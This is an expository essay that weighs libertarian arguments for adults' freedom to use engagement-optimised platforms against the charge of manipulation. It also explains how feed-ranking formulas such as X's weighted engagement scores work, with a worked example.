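# Should adults be free to choose engagement-optimised platforms? The libertarian case and the charge of manipulation

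## The dispute and the terms needed to judge it

An engagement-optimised platform is an app or website that ranks what each user sees by how likely it is to hold that user's attention. Software called a recommender system selects and orders the items, using past behaviour to predict the clicks, reactions, viewing time or return visits each will produce. Libertarians, who give individual liberty priority over most other political aims, argue that adults should be free to use such platforms even when others think doing so is unwise. Critics answer that the ranking shapes the choice libertarians want to protect, and some call this manipulation.

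### An hour on a video app

Suppose a woman opens a video app one evening, meaning to stay ten minutes. A recommender system picks the videos, and autoplay starts each one as soon as the last ends. She stays an hour and enjoys most of it. The next day she wishes she had stopped sooner.

Field research has found regret similar to hers. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 Android users aged 18 to 33 for a week and surveyed them after 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between the time people had meant to spend and the time they thought they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). With both in one model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. This suggests that the woman regrets the fifty minutes she had not planned more than the total time she spent. However, participants reported the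 gap and their regret in the same survey, so a bad mood afterwards could have raised both. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), an analysis of 34,313 smartphone screenshots, found only slightly more regret when people strayed from their intentions. Its participants most regretted viewing comments and algorithmically recommended content.

An hour-long session is also unusual. The median session that Ahmed and colleagues recorded lasted 1.4 minutes and the longest 149 minutes, but they counted a new session whenever a participant switched apps, so use may have felt less broken up than it looks in their data.

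Two claims about the woman's evening conflict. One is that she chose to open the app and to stay, so other people should leave her alone. The other is that engineers built the feed to keep her there, so her staying proves little about what she wanted.

Purser and Wertheimer (2025) took roughly these positions in *Mad Libs*, a written debate. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the American organisation Public Knowledge, wrote that "adults should retain the freedom to waste their time as they choose". Joel Wertheimer, a plaintiff's attorney, wanted users to be able to sue companies whose recommendation algorithms harm them, much as smokers sued tobacco companies. Regulators have made the critics' case too. The European Commission wrote in a press release on an unfinished investigation, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), that certain features of TikTok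 "fuel the urge to keep scrolling" and shift users' brains into "autopilot mode".

The two claims are factually compatible. A supermarket arranges its shelves to sell more, and shoppers still choose what they buy. The disagreement is over whether the design of the feed takes away some of the protection that an adult's choice would ordinarily have.

The dispute is also partly about who should do the work of resisting. In *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), the host, Robert Wiblin, said that he had blocked his newsfeeds, kept the apps off his phone and did not know his own passwords. A libertarian can point to such measures as proof that adults can look after themselves. Tristan Harris, who founded the Center for Humane Technology to campaign against harmful design, compared relying on them to telling a town that it must buy its own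 hazmat suits in case the new nuclear plant has a problem.

### Paternalism and autonomy

Paternalism, as analysed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, is interference with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, done only because of a belief that it will benefit them. A ten-minute limit that the woman sets on her own phone is therefore not paternalistic, because she has consented to it, even if it annoys her when it arrives.

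Hard paternalism restricts a competent adult's informed and voluntary choice for that adult's own good. An example is a law that makes a motorcyclist wear a helmet even though he knows the risk and prefers to ride without one.

Soft paternalists interfere with a choice only when it is not voluntary enough to count as the person's own, or to find out whether it is. The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher who held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. A passer-by sees a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. The two share no language and the man may not know of the danger, so the passer-by holds him back. If the man knows of the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist must let him go, but a hard paternalist may keep hold of him.

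Autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself by reasons and motives that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns whether a person can act on her desires, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are authentically hers. A person can also be autonomous in general but not in one part of her life. An addicted smoker, for example, may run her own affairs well and still be unable to control her smoking. The woman with the video app was free to close it at any moment, but it is harder to say whether her wish for one more video was authentically her own.

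Philosophers also distinguish basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible and independent person, from an ideal of complete authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. Any plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults, because legal responsibility and equal political standing are tied to it. A critic who shows only that the feed kept the woman short of the ideal therefore shows very little, since her friends, her upbringing and the advertisements on her way home do so too.

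### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

The kind of influence the feed exerts affects what anyone may do about it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define rational persuasion as an attempt to influence someone by offering reasons that the person can evaluate. A doctor persuades a patient to take a drug by explaining what it does and what will probably happen without it. They define coercion as influence that constrains a person's options until the only rational choice is the one the coercer intends. A robber coerces a pedestrian by threatening to kill him unless he hands over his money.

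The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a more detailed account of coercion in 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies. The coercer aims to stop someone from doing something and communicates a credible claim that doing it will bring a consequence bad enough to make it less attractive than not doing it. The target then holds back, partly because of that claim. Nobody made such a claim to the woman about closing the app. A streak, a running count of consecutive days of use that a user loses by staying away, is a little closer to coercion because it attaches a penalty to leaving. But the penalty is so small that the word would be less useful if it covered such cases.

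Manipulation is influence that people usually find objectionable and that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. A mother who makes her grown son feel guilty until he cancels a holiday has manipulated him. Philosophers dispute the exact definition. Susser and colleagues require the influence to be hidden, although guilt trips and nagging are usually obvious to their targets. Not everything between persuasion and coercion seems to count as manipulation either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, dressing up for a job interview is an attempt at non-rational influence, but it would be odd to call it manipulation.

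The charge of manipulation matters because philosophers commonly explain autonomy as acting on motives that manipulation did not produce. If the feed only tempted the woman, as a bakery window tempts people walking past, then spending the hour on it was probably her own choice, and only a hard paternalist could justify cutting it short for her sake. If the feed manipulated her, the choice may not have been fully her own, and a soft paternalist could support some intervention while still holding that informed and voluntary choices deserve respect. Much of the argument over adults' platforms is about whether they tempt or manipulate their users.

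### The user, the product and the seller

Proposals to regulate platforms differ in what they restrict. A law can restrict the user, for instance by limiting adults to an hour of video a day. It can restrict the product, for example by banning autoplay. Or it can restrict the seller's conduct, for instance by forbidding a company to deceive people about how its service works. An objection that defeats one of these rules may not apply to the others.

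The compulsory time limit is the clearest case of paternalism, since it restrains the same person it protects. If the woman's hour was voluntary, the limit is hard paternalism and the libertarian objection applies directly. The limit also faces a practical difficulty. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people dismissed timers, disabled reminders or gave up on lockout apps because they felt overly controlled. Those people had generally installed the tools themselves, and a state-imposed limit would presumably annoy them more.

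A ban on autoplay can be paternalistic towards viewers, although its supporters sometimes deny this because the ban restrains the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel example, in which a government stops companies from making cigarettes because smoking harms smokers. The law binds the manufacturers, but if smokers know and accept the risk, its purpose is still to protect people from something they consented to. The entry calls this impure paternalism. An autoplay ban has the same structure, because viewers who like autoplay lose it for their own good. But the comparison depends on viewers having the relevant information. If they do not understand how a feature affects their use, their consent counts for less and the ban looks more like soft paternalism.

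Some product rules avoid most of this objection. One example is a rule requiring an off switch, a control that lets a user disable a design feature while keeping the service. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) reports on a European plan to make platforms give users the right to one. The plan is part of the Digital Fairness Act, a proposed consumer law that is not yet in force. Under such a rule, a viewer who likes autoplay can keep it, so nobody can complain on her behalf that the state has overruled her. The company can still complain about cost or about limits on its freedom to design and publish, but those complaints are not about paternalism.

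A duty not to deceive takes nothing from the viewer, and libertarians generally accept laws against fraud. In their debate, Purser and Wertheimer disagreed about how far such a duty reaches. Purser argued that the successful tobacco lawsuits rested on fraud, misrepresentation and failure to warn, and that addictiveness alone was never the legal wrong. If she is right, a rule against deception may do little for the woman with the video app, because her evening could have gone the same way without anyone lying to her. Wertheimer wanted to go beyond deceit and make companies answer in court for recommendations made without due care. He accepted that recommendations on TikTok and YouTube might get worse as a result, which he thought a good thing. A rule about the seller's conduct can therefore change the product for everyone, including the people who were happy with it, so a judge has to look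 at its likely effects as well as its wording.

Arguments for regulation have the same limits. Proof that a company lied about its feed would justify penalising the company for lying, but it would not justify telling an adult when to stop watching.

### Why adults are the hard case

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts some protection of children. Purser, who would leave adults alone, suggested that laws could give minors non-personalised recommendations by default, or require continuously scrolling apps to impose breaks on them after long sessions. Mill gave an old philosophical ground for this difference. He thought that the burden of proof falls on those who oppose paternalism when it concerns a child, but on those who propose it when it concerns an adult of sound mind. The rule for adults is the presumption of liberty, under which anyone who would restrict an adult's choice must justify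 the restriction.

Evidence that settles the matter for a fourteen-year-old can therefore fall short for a woman of forty, even if the same feed affects both in the same way. This distinction is easy to lose in current debate because the phrase "addictive design" now covers both groups. It refers to features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and streaks, when people describe them as encouraging compulsive or excessive use. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the term recently appeared for the first time in the operative provisions of EU legislative texts. It appears in both the proposed KIDS Act, which concerns children, and the Digital Fairness Act, which covers consumers in general.

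Adults also differ from one another. The European Commission's findings on TikTok mention "vulnerable adults" alongside minors, which suggests that some adults might need more help than most with their choices. Meinhardt and colleagues found such differences in a week-long field study of 104 people, whose phones interrupted them after fifteen minutes of scrolling. Participants with low impulsivity found the different types of interruption about equally effective, while highly impulsive participants responded best to a plain pop-up that told them to take a break. A compulsory limit strict enough to help impulsive adults would also bind many who can stop unaided. An interruption that people choose for themselves raises no comparable problem.

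### The order of questions

Some of the questions that a proposed restriction raises depend on the answers to others. Nobody can say whether the woman's hour was voluntary without knowing what the feed did to prolong it, and the case for restricting her use changes completely if the use harms other people. Anyone judging a proposal that covers adults has to ask:

1. What does the presumption of liberty protect, and what does it already allow the law to forbid?
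2. What does the feed do, and for what result does the company optimise it?
3. Is the adult's use voluntary?
4. Is the feed's influence manipulation, and does manipulation require an intention?
5. Does the harm fall on the user or on other people?
6. Which rule, if any, do the answers justify, and is it compatible with rights of free speech?

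## State the libertarian case and what it already concedes

Libertarians can defend the woman's hour on the video app with four arguments. She knows her own life better than an official does. Her time and attention belong to her. A regulator cannot find out what millions of viewers want from their evenings. Regulators also have interests of their own. These arguments rest on different premises, so a critic who refutes one may not have refuted the others.

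### Harm to others and knowledge of oneself

Mill's rule about harm to others, now called the harm principle, holds that an adult's own good, "either physical or moral", is not enough to justify compelling him (*On Liberty*, 1859). Friends and officials may reason or plead with him, but they may not force or punish him.

Mill treated utility, not natural right, as the final test in ethics, so to defend this principle he had to show that people do better when others leave them alone. He argued that a person cares more about her own well-being than almost anyone else does, and knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. Officials have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false, or true of most people but not of her. He concluded that the mistakes adults make against advice do far less damage than letting others constrain them for their own good.

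He thought the public's record provided an even stronger argument. When a majority interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly, because people mistake their own distaste for harm to someone else. His examples include the Puritans of New England and Commonwealth Britain, who tried to suppress music, dancing, public games and the theatre.

An official can see from the woman's screen-time record that she watched an hour of videos, but not whether she was recovering from a double shift or putting off a phone call. She knows that, but she may know very little about how the feed chose the next video. Mill partly allowed for such ignorance by letting the state require a warning label on poison, since no buyer can wish not to know that it is dangerous. And because his case rests on consequences, a study showing that a restriction left adults better off by their own standards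 would weaken it, though he would have expected such results to be rare.

Mill was not a libertarian in the modern sense. He thought society could compel people to testify in court, share in the common defence and sometimes save a life. He also considered trade a social act and thought the case for free trade was separate from the principle of liberty. He held that limits on how producers work are wrong only when they fail to bring about the results the state wants. A company therefore cannot use the harm principle to defend its own design decisions, but its customers can, because Mill objected that laws making a product impossible or difficult to obtain infringe the buyer's liberty.

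Mill was least certain about sellers who profit from excess. He thought the law must tolerate gambling, but could not decide whether it must also tolerate the keeper of a gambling house. He saw considerable force in the view that people should choose without interference from those who "stimulate their inclinations for interested purposes of their own". He opposed banning alcohol because most dealers serve legitimate customers, but he called the dealers' interest in drunkenness "a real evil" that justified restrictions and guarantees. He accepted licensing and rules on opening hours for the sake of public order. He rejected taxes meant only to deter drinkers. He also rejected limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, which he said treated workers like children.

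He would almost certainly have objected to a compulsory daily limit on adults' platform use. It is harder to guess what he would have thought of rules for a company that earns more the longer its customers stay.

### Self-ownership and voluntary exchange

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, began from rights rather than good results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, respect for individual rights was his main standard for judging what a state does. His first premise is that each person has the right to decide what she does and what becomes of her, which earlier theorists described as having property in oneself and philosophers now call self-ownership. His second is that she may permit others to do things to her that they would otherwise have no right to do, unless she has an obligation to a third party. It follows that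 no one may stop an adult and a company from dealing with each other voluntarily if they wrong nobody else, and that the state may not forbid an activity to people "for their own good or protection".

This conclusion is firmer than Mill's, because it would stand even if someone proved that the woman would be happier with a time limit. It also depends heavily on how strong the rights it assumes are, and Nozick admitted in his preface that his book contains no precise theory of their moral basis. Readers who believe that people own themselves, but that small restrictions are still acceptable for large benefits, will find little in the book to change their minds.

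The libertarian case also depends on what counts as voluntary. Nozick argued that a choice can be voluntary even when the alternatives are poor. He imagined twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all rank the members of the other sex in the same order. The two favourites marry, then the next two, until the last man and the last woman can only marry each other or stay single. He argued that this last couple marries voluntarily because everyone who narrowed their options had the right to do so. By the same reasoning, someone who joins an app only because all her friends have moved there joins voluntarily, since her friends had every right to move.

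The company's own conduct is a harder case. On this account, other people's actions leave a choice voluntary only if those people had the right to act as they did. Whether the woman stayed voluntarily therefore depends on whether the company had the right to influence her in that way, so a libertarian cannot settle the matter by replying that she stayed voluntarily. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a related objection to defining freedom through rights. He pointed out that if force counts as force only when it violates a right, a justly convicted prisoner is not forced to stay in his cell.

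Property rights also protect the platform's owner. An essay on content moderation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that owners may exclude speech they dislike because nobody has a right to use other people's property without consent. It calls businesses "satisfiers, not judges" of what people want. The same reasoning would let an owner rank posts however she likes. But ownership has limits on any libertarian view. Nozick wrote that owning a knife lets him leave it where he likes, but not in someone else's chest, and owning a feed likewise does not settle what its owner may do to people with it.

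### What regulators know and what they want

Even a regulator who cares only about users has to know what would help them. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic statement of this problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places and is scattered among millions of people. Only those people know how much each of their aims matters to them relative to the others. No central authority can collect all this knowledge, so decisions go better when the people who have it make them. Prices let those people adjust to one another. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without knowing why.

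An official who sets a one-hour limit on video would need to know what the second hour does for each viewer. For one it replaces sleep, for another it replaces an equally idle hour of television, and for a third it is the only company he has that day. The International Center for Law & Economics' *A Law & Economics Approach to Social-Media Regulation* applies similar reasoning to the companies. A platform has to satisfy viewers, advertisers and the people who make its content, and it loses money if any of them leave. The essay argues that a firm under this pressure can usually balance their interests better than a legislature can.

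As evidence, it quotes research on the aftermath of YouTube's settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission over children's data. After YouTube limited personalised advertising on videos for children, creators of those videos produced 13% less content, and views of their channels fell by 22%. The figures illustrate well how a privacy rule can shrink the supply of something people were using. They do not show whether families were worse off overall, because they do not measure the value of the privacy that children gained.

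The argument from scattered knowledge is weaker for feeds. Most are free, so the company can't learn from a price how much a user values another hour. It observes her clicks and viewing time instead. If those measures track her considered preferences badly, the company lacks the same knowledge as the regulator. The International Center for Law & Economics itself concedes that advertisers may prefer content that holds users' attention even when it harms society. Scattered knowledge is therefore a strong objection to a uniform time limit but a weak one to an off switch, which leaves the decision to the user, who knows her own circumstances best.

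The fourth argument concerns motives. Public choice theory, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped to found with *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), assumes that voters, politicians and officials largely pursue their own interests, just as economists assume people do in markets. A second premise is that a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake. George Stigler concluded in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by keeping out new competitors.

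Platform rules can serve interests other than those of users in many ways. A large company can afford audits and lawyers that a start-up cannot. Newspapers and broadcasters compete with feeds for the same hours, so they gain when the law makes feeds less engaging. Politicians may welcome power over companies that carry criticism of them. Libertarians therefore argue that we should compare real markets with real governments, including the failings of both.

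But self-interested officials also administer the laws against theft and fraud, which libertarians want to keep. The argument therefore cannot rule out a restriction by itself, but it can justify requiring more evidence for one and preferring simple rules that leave officials little discretion.

### Whether producers create the wants they satisfy

All these arguments treat the woman's wants as her own. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith questioned that assumption in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He described a "dependence effect", by which the process that satisfies wants also creates them. This happens passively when people come to want what their neighbours have, and deliberately when producers use advertising and salesmanship. Galbraith concluded that many private wants in a rich society could not be urgent, since people would not have them if nobody made the goods. He thought such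 a society should spend more on public services instead. Autoplay looks like a small example of this effect, because the app supplies the next video and also creates the wish to see it.

Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that people learn almost all their wants from others, and suggested that the innate ones probably stop at food, shelter and sex. But he denied that a want must be unimportant if it isn't innate. Nobody felt a need for literature before someone had produced any. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was not "original with myself", and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy poetry. If Galbraith's reasoning were sound, literature would be nearly worthless.

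This is a convincing answer to the general theory. A critic of feeds needs to show more than that the woman would never have wanted a certain video if the app had not shown it to her, because she would never have wanted most of the music she loves if nobody had introduced her to it.

Hayek conceded, however, that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He gave two reasons for thinking that no producer can. Rival producers are all trying to influence the same consumer, who still chooses between their offers. The example of other consumers also influences her more than any single seller does.

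Both reasons apply less well inside a feed than in a street of shops. The woman can still close one app and open another, so companies still compete. But within the app, a single company selects which of the competing videos she sees, and which other users' examples reach her and in what order. This is far from proof that the company determines what she wants, since predicting what someone will watch is different from controlling it. But it does mean that extending Hayek's confidence to feeds requires new evidence.

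### Advertising and desires that people endorse

Philosophers of business carried on the same argument about advertising. Robert Arrington defended the industry in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982). He accepted Hayek's point that the origin of a desire cannot settle whether it is a person's own, and argued that a desire is autonomous if the person is content to have it and act on it. On this account, if a man buys hair dye because an advertisement linked it with youth, the desire is his as long as he is happy to have it. Arrington's evidence that people generally accept such desires was that they keep buying the same products without regret.

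He also set a high standard for control. An advertiser controls a buyer only if she intends him to act in a certain way, her intention brings the act about, and she means to ensure that all the necessary conditions are in place. Most advertisers, he argued, appeal to desires people already have and hope the appeal works. He granted that a particular advertisement might control somebody, but denied that advertising usually does.

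Roger Crisp answered him in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (1987), arguing mainly that a person's acceptance of a desire means little if she does not know how she acquired it. He thought most people strongly wish not to be moved by desires that others have planted in them without their knowledge. A man who buys hair dye may be content only because he has never found out what the advertisement did to him. Crisp would ask whether the man still endorsed the desire once he understood where it came from.

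These two tests give different results for platforms. The woman's hour is a mixed case under Arrington's test. She enjoyed most of it but regretted the unplanned part, and repeated use with regret is not the pattern he relied on. Under Crisp's test, her regret matters less than what she would want if she knew how the feed had selected each video. Some people would pass this test easily, including the engineers who build recommender systems and still watch what those systems suggest. Crisp's test can also give odd results. A man might disown his love of opera on learning that he had picked it up from a snobbish father, but it would be strange to conclude that the love had never been his.

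Crisp found a gap in the libertarian case. Hayek showed that a want can come from outside a person and still be her own, but it does not follow that every want from outside is her own, however it got there.

### Novels, pinball and feeds

Many libertarians doubt that feeds raise a new problem. Peter Suderman, an editor at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, made this case in an essay for American Compass, a conservative think tank, opposing US Senate proposals to ban features such as infinite scroll. In the early 1800s, he wrote, critics feared that novels would absorb young women and cut them off from everyday life. In 1942 the mayor of New York sent police to seize the city's pinball machines, and they took more than 2,000 on the first day. Pinball stayed illegal there until 1976. Suderman sees the same complaint in each of these cases, that an entertainment is too seductive for ordinary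 people to be trusted with.

His colleague Jacob Sullum offers another example in *We Don't Need a War on Screen Time* (2023), a review of a book by the law professor Gaia Bernstein. Israel once had a single, government-run television channel, which removed the colour from its programmes so that viewers would not find them too attractive. Israelis bought a device, the "anti-eraser", that put the colour back.

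These episodes support Mill's warning about the public's record, and they show that a mistaken ban can last for decades, as New York's did. They are weaker evidence that today's critics are wrong, because a list of alarms that now look silly leaves out the ones that proved right, such as the early warnings about cigarettes. The alarm over pinball was also about more than wasted time. Suderman himself reports that the arcades sometimes hosted gambling, and that wives complained of husbands who had lost whole pay packets.

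His second argument is that leaving is easy. He logs off Twitter most days, paused his Facebook account years ago and has never joined TikTok. MySpace and Friendster once looked permanent and then faded. Facebook's daily users in the United States and Canada fell for two consecutive quarters at the end of 2020, during a pandemic that should have helped it. This is good evidence against the idea that a platform can keep a whole population from leaving, but weaker evidence about how easily any one person can leave. Users who left MySpace mostly went to other social networks, and a fall in the number of users does not show how many of those who remained had tried to stop. Other kinds of evidence are needed to tell whether heavy use reflects addiction or a strong preference.

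Suderman's third argument is that every medium is in the attention business. Novelists write plot twists to keep readers turning pages, journalists labour over headlines, and he hopes that readers of his essay will stay to the end. But an honest car dealer and a crooked one both want to make a sale, and they go about it very differently. We should judge a feed by how the company gets attention, which we can't infer from the fact that it seeks attention.

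Sullum adds that the features critics call abusive are often the ones that make a product pleasant to use. If users got nothing from them, he argues, a company would gain an advantage over its competitors by dropping them. He points out that Netflix plays the next episode automatically even though it earns most of its money from subscriptions rather than advertising. This is a good reply to the claim that autoplay exists only to sell advertising, but a subscription company also benefits when people watch more, because they are less likely to cancel. The argument about competition also assumes that people choose between apps after reflection, whereas much of the dispute is about what they do in the moment.

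Long hours of use would not show that a feed differs in kind from a novel or a pinball machine. According to Suderman, the average American household watched more than four and a half hours of television a day in the early 1950s and nearly nine by 2010, though these figures cover whole households and so overstate what one person watched. Popularity and the alarm of older people would not show it either, since novels were also popular and alarmed older people.

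Personalisation is a better candidate for what separates a feed from a novel. A novel is the same for every reader and doesn't change during reading, whereas a recommender system picks each item based on how the viewer responded to the last one. Researchers could test whether this matters by giving some people a personalised feed and others the same stock of videos in an order that ignores their behaviour. If the first group only enjoyed the videos more, the feed would be like a better novel. If they also spent more time they later regretted, the comparison with novels would start to fail.

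Platforms also conceal how they select what people see. A reader can recognise a cliffhanger on the page, but a viewer can't see why the system chose a video for her or the thousands of others it passed over. If people changed their behaviour once they understood the selection, that would suggest their ignorance had helped keep them on the platform. If they understood it and carried on as before, the libertarian would have a strong reply to the charge of manipulation.

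Suderman says that online media differ from older media "only in degree, not in kind". How much this matters depends on which libertarian argument he is defending. A difference of degree can defeat Mill's argument from consequences, because a large enough harm to users could outweigh the benefits of leaving them alone. It can't defeat Nozick's argument, which considers only whether the company violated somebody's rights. On that view, if novels are permissible, so is a feed that is a thousand times as absorbing.

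### The exceptions libertarians accept

The libertarians in this debate all accept some limits on what companies may do to adults. Nozick's minimal state protects people against force, theft and fraud, and it enforces contracts. Mill, for different reasons, also accepted that the law may act against force and fraud, and he protected dealings between adults only where their consent was "free, voluntary, and undeceived". The International Center for Law & Economics, which is sceptical of most social media regulation, calls it a clear harm when companies misrepresent what data they collect or how they use it. It also accepts that harm to people outside the transaction can sometimes justify a rule.

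As they stand, these exceptions cover little of the woman's evening. Nobody forced her to watch. The company would have committed fraud if it had sold her a time-limit setting that it knew did nothing. It would have broken a contract if it had promised to show videos in date order and then ranked them by predicted viewing time. In practice, companies write their own terms and tend to promise little about how they will rank content.

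Children are the other exception, as they were for Mill, though some libertarians reject a large role for the state here. Sémanne (2025), in *State Primary Socialization Indoctrination*, argues that parents, rather than the state, should protect children. He objects to measures such as the forty-minute default on the youth version of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, because he thinks they teach children to depend on the state. He does not suggest that a fourteen-year-old should have the freedom of an adult.

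Critics who call feeds manipulative are trying to add manipulation to this list of exceptions. Libertarians make an exception for fraud because a person who has been lied to did not agree to what she actually got, so respect for her choices gives no reason to uphold the deal. Force is an exception for a similar reason. If manipulation also spoils consent, a libertarian who allows laws against fraud needs to explain why manipulation should be different. That leaves open whether manipulation is similar enough to fraud to justify a law against it.

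Critics can also appeal to an exception in Mill's bridge example. He allows a passer-by to restrain, and not merely warn, a person in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents the full use of reason. To apply this exception to someone in the "autopilot mode" that the European Commission attributes to TikTok's design, critics would need evidence of something much stronger than ordinary absorption. Mill was describing a person who cannot stop to think, and most people absorbed in a video can still put down the phone when the doorbell rings.

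If the charge of manipulation succeeds, it would weaken three of the four libertarian arguments. The woman's staying on the platform would no longer be good evidence of what she knows to be best for her. On Nozick's account, the company may have had no right to influence her as it did, in which case her use was not voluntary. Her viewing time would also give false information about what she wants. The public choice argument would be unaffected, because proof that a company manipulates its users does not improve the motives of the officials who would supervise it.

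## Find out what the feed is built to do

Whether a feed tempts people or manipulates them depends partly on how its software decides what to show. The best public example is X, formerly Twitter. In August 2026 X published the code that ranks its default feed, "For You", and the weight it gives each kind of response, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X carries more short posts than videos, but the user behaviour it relies on is typical. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the large platforms all came to infer preferences from how long people look at an item, whether they finish it, and whether they share it or comment.

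### From thousands of posts to one feed

When a user opens the app, the software starts by gathering candidate posts to rank. According to X's documentation, these come from the accounts the user follows and from a worldwide pool of other posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, puts their number at a few thousand, of which 35 end up in the feed.

A model trained on past behaviour then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. It estimates how likely this particular user is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds she will spend looking at it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

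score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a predicted response and each w is the weight the company has given it. In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234, while each second of viewing added 0.004. A one-in-ten chance of a like therefore adds 0.05 to a post's score, and a one-in-fifty chance of a reply adds 0.10. Rare actions have large weights partly because they would otherwise hardly affect the total.

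The software then adjusts the scores and sorts the posts. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, so that one person does not fill the screen, and posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. Finally, the system records how the user responds to the posts she sees, which affects the posts it finds for her next time.

The basic formula dates from at least 2023, when Twitter first published its version. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* described the same multiplication and addition, and noted that no major social media platform had released its formula before. The weights change often, however. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who read a later release, reports that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and that the weight for tapping "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. He also found that X now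 labels posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies will not count towards these posts' ranking, but Mick could not confirm that this rule was active because one switch is missing from the public code. Outsiders can therefore learn the feed's design from what X publishes, but not everything about how it runs on a given day.

### A worked example

Suppose the video app is ranking three videos for the woman who meant to stay ten minutes. One shows two drivers arguing over a parking space, another shows dogs on a beach, and the third explains how to fix a dripping tap. Her own tap has dripped for a month, and if asked the next day which video she was glad to have seen, she would choose the tap video.

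The company weights a like at 1, a comment at 10 and each minute of viewing at 1. It can also predict whether the user would later call a video worth her time, but it weights that prediction at 0. These numbers are invented.

| Video | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Minutes watched | Chance she later calls it worth her time | Score with last weight at 0 | Score with last weight at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
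| Drivers arguing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.05 | 4.05 |
| Dogs on a beach | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.30 | 3.80 |
| Mending a tap | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 5.30 |

With the first set of weights, the argument ranks first, the dogs second and the tap last. Most of the argument's score comes from the one-in-five chance that she will comment on it. If the company raises the last weight from 0 to 5 and changes nothing else, the tap ranks first, the argument second and the dogs last.

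The software served her better without knowing more about her, since its predictions were the same both times. Removing the reward for arguments would not be enough. If the company keeps the last weight at 0 and also cuts the weight for comments to 0, the dogs come first with 1.10, the argument scores 1.05 and the tap is still last with 0.70, because none of the remaining measures captures why she would value it.

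The column that counts in the tap video's favour is also the hardest to fill in. A company can count likes and minutes for every video it shows, but it has to ask people whether a video was worth their time, and most will not answer.

### Why behaviour is an imperfect guide

Engineers had good reasons for relying on behaviour. *Agentic AI* cites research from 2008 which found that people produce far more behavioural data than ratings, and that behavioural data avoid the problem of people using rating scales differently. People also misreport what they want. Someone may say in a survey that she likes documentaries but watch cookery contests every night, and it isn't obvious that her survey answer is right.

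But a user may reply to a post because she agrees with it or because it made her furious, and the X formula gives both replies the same weight. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms misread angry engagement as a wish for more of the same.

Behaviour also depends on what was on offer. If the tap video never reaches the woman's screen, her record will contain no sign that she wanted it. A record of behaviour also captures the moment of choice, when people often act quickly and out of habit. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) connects this with the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, reflective thinking. Feeds learn mostly from the first kind. The woman's hour of viewing goes into the data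 that evening, but her regret the next morning is recorded only if it leads her to open the app less often.

Researchers usually compare revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, with stated preferences, which people report when asked. A stated preference is not quite a considered preference either, since people can answer a survey as carelessly as they scroll, but a question at least gives them a chance to reflect.

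### Engagement ranking against the alternatives

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative comparison, an audit of Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked users questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

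People rated the tweets chosen by engagement slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings are spread), but rated the political tweets it chose lower, by 0.18. The tweets in the engagement feed also expressed much more anger, by 0.47, and made readers feel both angrier and a little happier. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking, so the extra time came with almost no extra stated value overall and less stated value for political tweets.

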